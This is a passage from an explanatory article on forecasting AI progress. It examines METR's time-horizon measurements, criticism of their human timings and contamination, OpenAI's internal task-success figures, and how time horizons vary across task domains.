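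Human time may also be a poor measure of how hard some work is for AI. SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark, consists of freelance programming jobs with real prices. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but OpenAI found that price didn't correlate with a model's success rate. Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

### Witkin's objection to the human times

Witkin considers METR's human timings a more serious problem than the unrealistic tasks. METR's staff recruited the testers mainly through their own professional network. By his count, the times for the 97 HCAST tasks in the first suite come from 286 successful attempts, about three per task, many of them by the same people. He argues that nobody can generalise from so few people to software engineers as a whole.

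He also objects that METR paid testers by the hour, which rewards slow work. But METR added a bonus for success and a larger one for the fastest success. Under the scheme Witkin describes, if a task takes testers two hours on average, a tester on $100 an hour who finishes first, in one hour, earns $100 in wages and $300 in bonuses. One who succeeds in three hours earns $300 in wages and a $100 bonus. The total is the same for a third of the time, so testers who expect to be fastest have good reason to hurry, though those with no chance of finishing first do not.

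Kwa responds to this kind of criticism in his note, without naming Witkin. He grants that top engineers would be faster than METR's testers and that the tasks have few timed attempts. But adding random noise to the human times barely changed the results. METR's tasks also span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so he argues that even an error that grew with task length wouldn't affect the doubling time much.

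This is a better defence of the long-run trend than of a single gap. A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings. If METR's times were right for the shortest tasks but double the true times for the longest, one of those 13 doublings would be false, and the true doubling time would be about 8% longer. A gap from 30 minutes to 2 hours covers only two doublings, so the same error across that gap would make half of the apparent progress false.

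Witkin also worries about *contamination*, which occurs when a model has seen a test's tasks or solutions in its training data. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the first suite. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. If newer models have memorised more of this material, some of the measured progress is recall. When Barry recalculated time horizons without METR's public tasks, most changed little, which is partly reassuring, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell sharply.

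### What happens inside AI companies

Since September 2026, outsiders have been able to compare METR's results with figures on everyday work at an AI company. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam concludes from those figures that AI is far less capable at real research tasks than METR's results suggest.

Naam starts from a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon:

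new 80% time horizon = old 80% time horizon × 2^(points gained / 5)

At Anthropic's earlier pace of 13.6 points a year on its own version of the index, the rule implies one doubling every 134 days, close to the 131 days METR measured.

He then compares the converted scores with the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time inside each company.

| Company | 80% time horizon on real tasks | Ratio of the converted score to it | Time horizon this implies from the index |
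|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes | 33 | 8.8 hours |
| Google | 9 minutes | 41 | 6.2 hours |

Ratios of 33 and 41 are both a little over five doublings, or nearly two years of progress at METR's pace. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Google's data cover only one period, so they can't show how fast the time horizon is growing. Naam reports that the time horizon in OpenAI's data grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

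### Do the two time horizons measure the same thing?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company produced its first set of figures, which differ from METR's in almost every respect.

| | METR's first two suites | OpenAI's September figures |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed collection of self-contained tasks | Whatever researchers asked agents to do |
| Human time | Mostly timed, using people new to the project | Estimated |
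| Judge of success | A scoring program | An AI agent that classifies the outcome |
| Unclear outcomes | Rare, because every task has a scoring rule | Left out |
| Human help | None | At least one intervention in over half of successful 4-to-8-hour tasks |

The estimates of human time could account for much of the difference. An OpenAI researcher already knows the company's code, while METR's testers are new to the code they work on. Naam cites estimates that an expert in the field could be as much as ten times as fast as the people METR timed. If OpenAI's estimates are for a person with that much context, and the full factor of ten applies, Naam's ratios fall to 3.3 and 4.1, or seven to nine months of progress instead of nearly two years.

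The 80% time horizon is also very sensitive to bad requests. If 10% of requests are impossible, a model has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which is odds of 8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. With a success curve of slope b = 0.7, this halves the 80% time horizon. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, but its size is a matter of judgement.

Leaving out work with unclear outcomes probably has the opposite effect. AI may well do worst when results are hard to judge, so the success rates may be too high for research as a whole.

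OpenAI published a second report under the same name on 18 November, this time with success rates for work that agents completed on their own. It gives rates for two bands of task length in March and October. The lower half of the table shows time horizons estimated from these rates by placing each band at its geometric mean (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's success curve through the two points.

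| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Estimated 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Estimated 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

OpenAI's agents reached 50% success on real work tasks of about 2 hours in October 2026, 14 months after GPT-5 reached that length on METR's first suite. Task length in OpenAI's work doubles every five months, only slightly slower than the 131 days on METR's tests. At OpenAI's pace, a fourfold increase would take about ten months.

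At 80% success, a fourfold increase in the time horizon would take more than three years. This agrees with Naam's conclusion about slow growth, but the estimate is fragile because it extrapolates the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the October success rate on the longer band had been 30% instead of 35%, the 80% time horizon would be 36 minutes, more than double the current estimate, even though the agents would have done worse. The 50% time horizon would change by only 11 minutes.

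The mix of tasks may also have changed over those seven months. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. The figures overstate progress if researchers have learned what agents are good at, but understate it if they have begun to delegate harder work of the same length. METR avoids this problem when measuring a gap because it uses a fixed suite of tasks.

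The company data therefore support Naam more on the level of AI ability than on how fast it is growing. Someone who takes METR's hours as hours of work at an AI company will expect far too much, but the length of the work AI can do there with 50% success seems to be growing almost as quickly as the tests suggest.

### Work that calls for judgement

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks without a clear right answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

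METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably below the level at which a model would be useful to METR's staff. A forecaster can't calculate a doubling time, and therefore a gap, from a change between two verbal grades. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

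METR has also tried measuring research by its cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which a human and an AI achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value below that budget and the human is better value above it.

METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, to make training 1% faster. Each model started from a highly optimised record and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300, equal to about 22 hours of human pay.

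That is a substantial improvement on a project where most of the human effort went into ideas that failed. But METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, and a growth rate can't be calculated from a starting value of zero. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI's ideas could in principle be used, though many weren't very original. The speedrun also has an objective score, the training time, so its results are easier to check than a choice of research direction.

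### Other kinds of tasks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond software and found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. Time horizons for mathematics were fairly close to those for software, while those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived images poorly.

A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At the long-run pace of 207 days per doubling, AI would reach a given time horizon in visual computer use three to four years after reaching it in software. If both fields kept the same doubling time, going from 30 minutes to 2 hours would take equally long in each. The software result would then predict how long that gap lasts in visual computer use, but would predict its start very poorly.

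AI is even further behind on physical work. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of about 2 minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

### Which work does a short gap cover?

A short gap is direct evidence of rapid progress on software, machine-learning and security tasks that a skilled newcomer could start from written instructions and that a program can check. Examples include converting a set of data files, finding a reproducible bug, and speeding up a program whose correct output is already known.

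"Software" is too broad a category. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor training runs but 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some of the difference may come from task length, since checking on a training run probably takes less time than writing a serving system. But a forecaster who works on serving systems should expect a later start than METR's chart suggests.

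AI can also be very useful well before it can do a job alone. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers in an OpenAI poll preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. Researchers can steer the agent and correct its mistakes, but an unaided success rate doesn't include the benefit of that help.

How much a whole job speeds up depends on the parts AI can't do. Suppose a ten-hour job has eight hours of checkable coding and two hours of deciding what to build and whether the result is good enough. If AI does the coding instantly, the job still takes two hours, so it gets at most five times faster. Another fourfold rise in the time horizon for coding would not shorten it further. OpenAI expects the same in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of researchers' effort and becoming the main bottlenecks.
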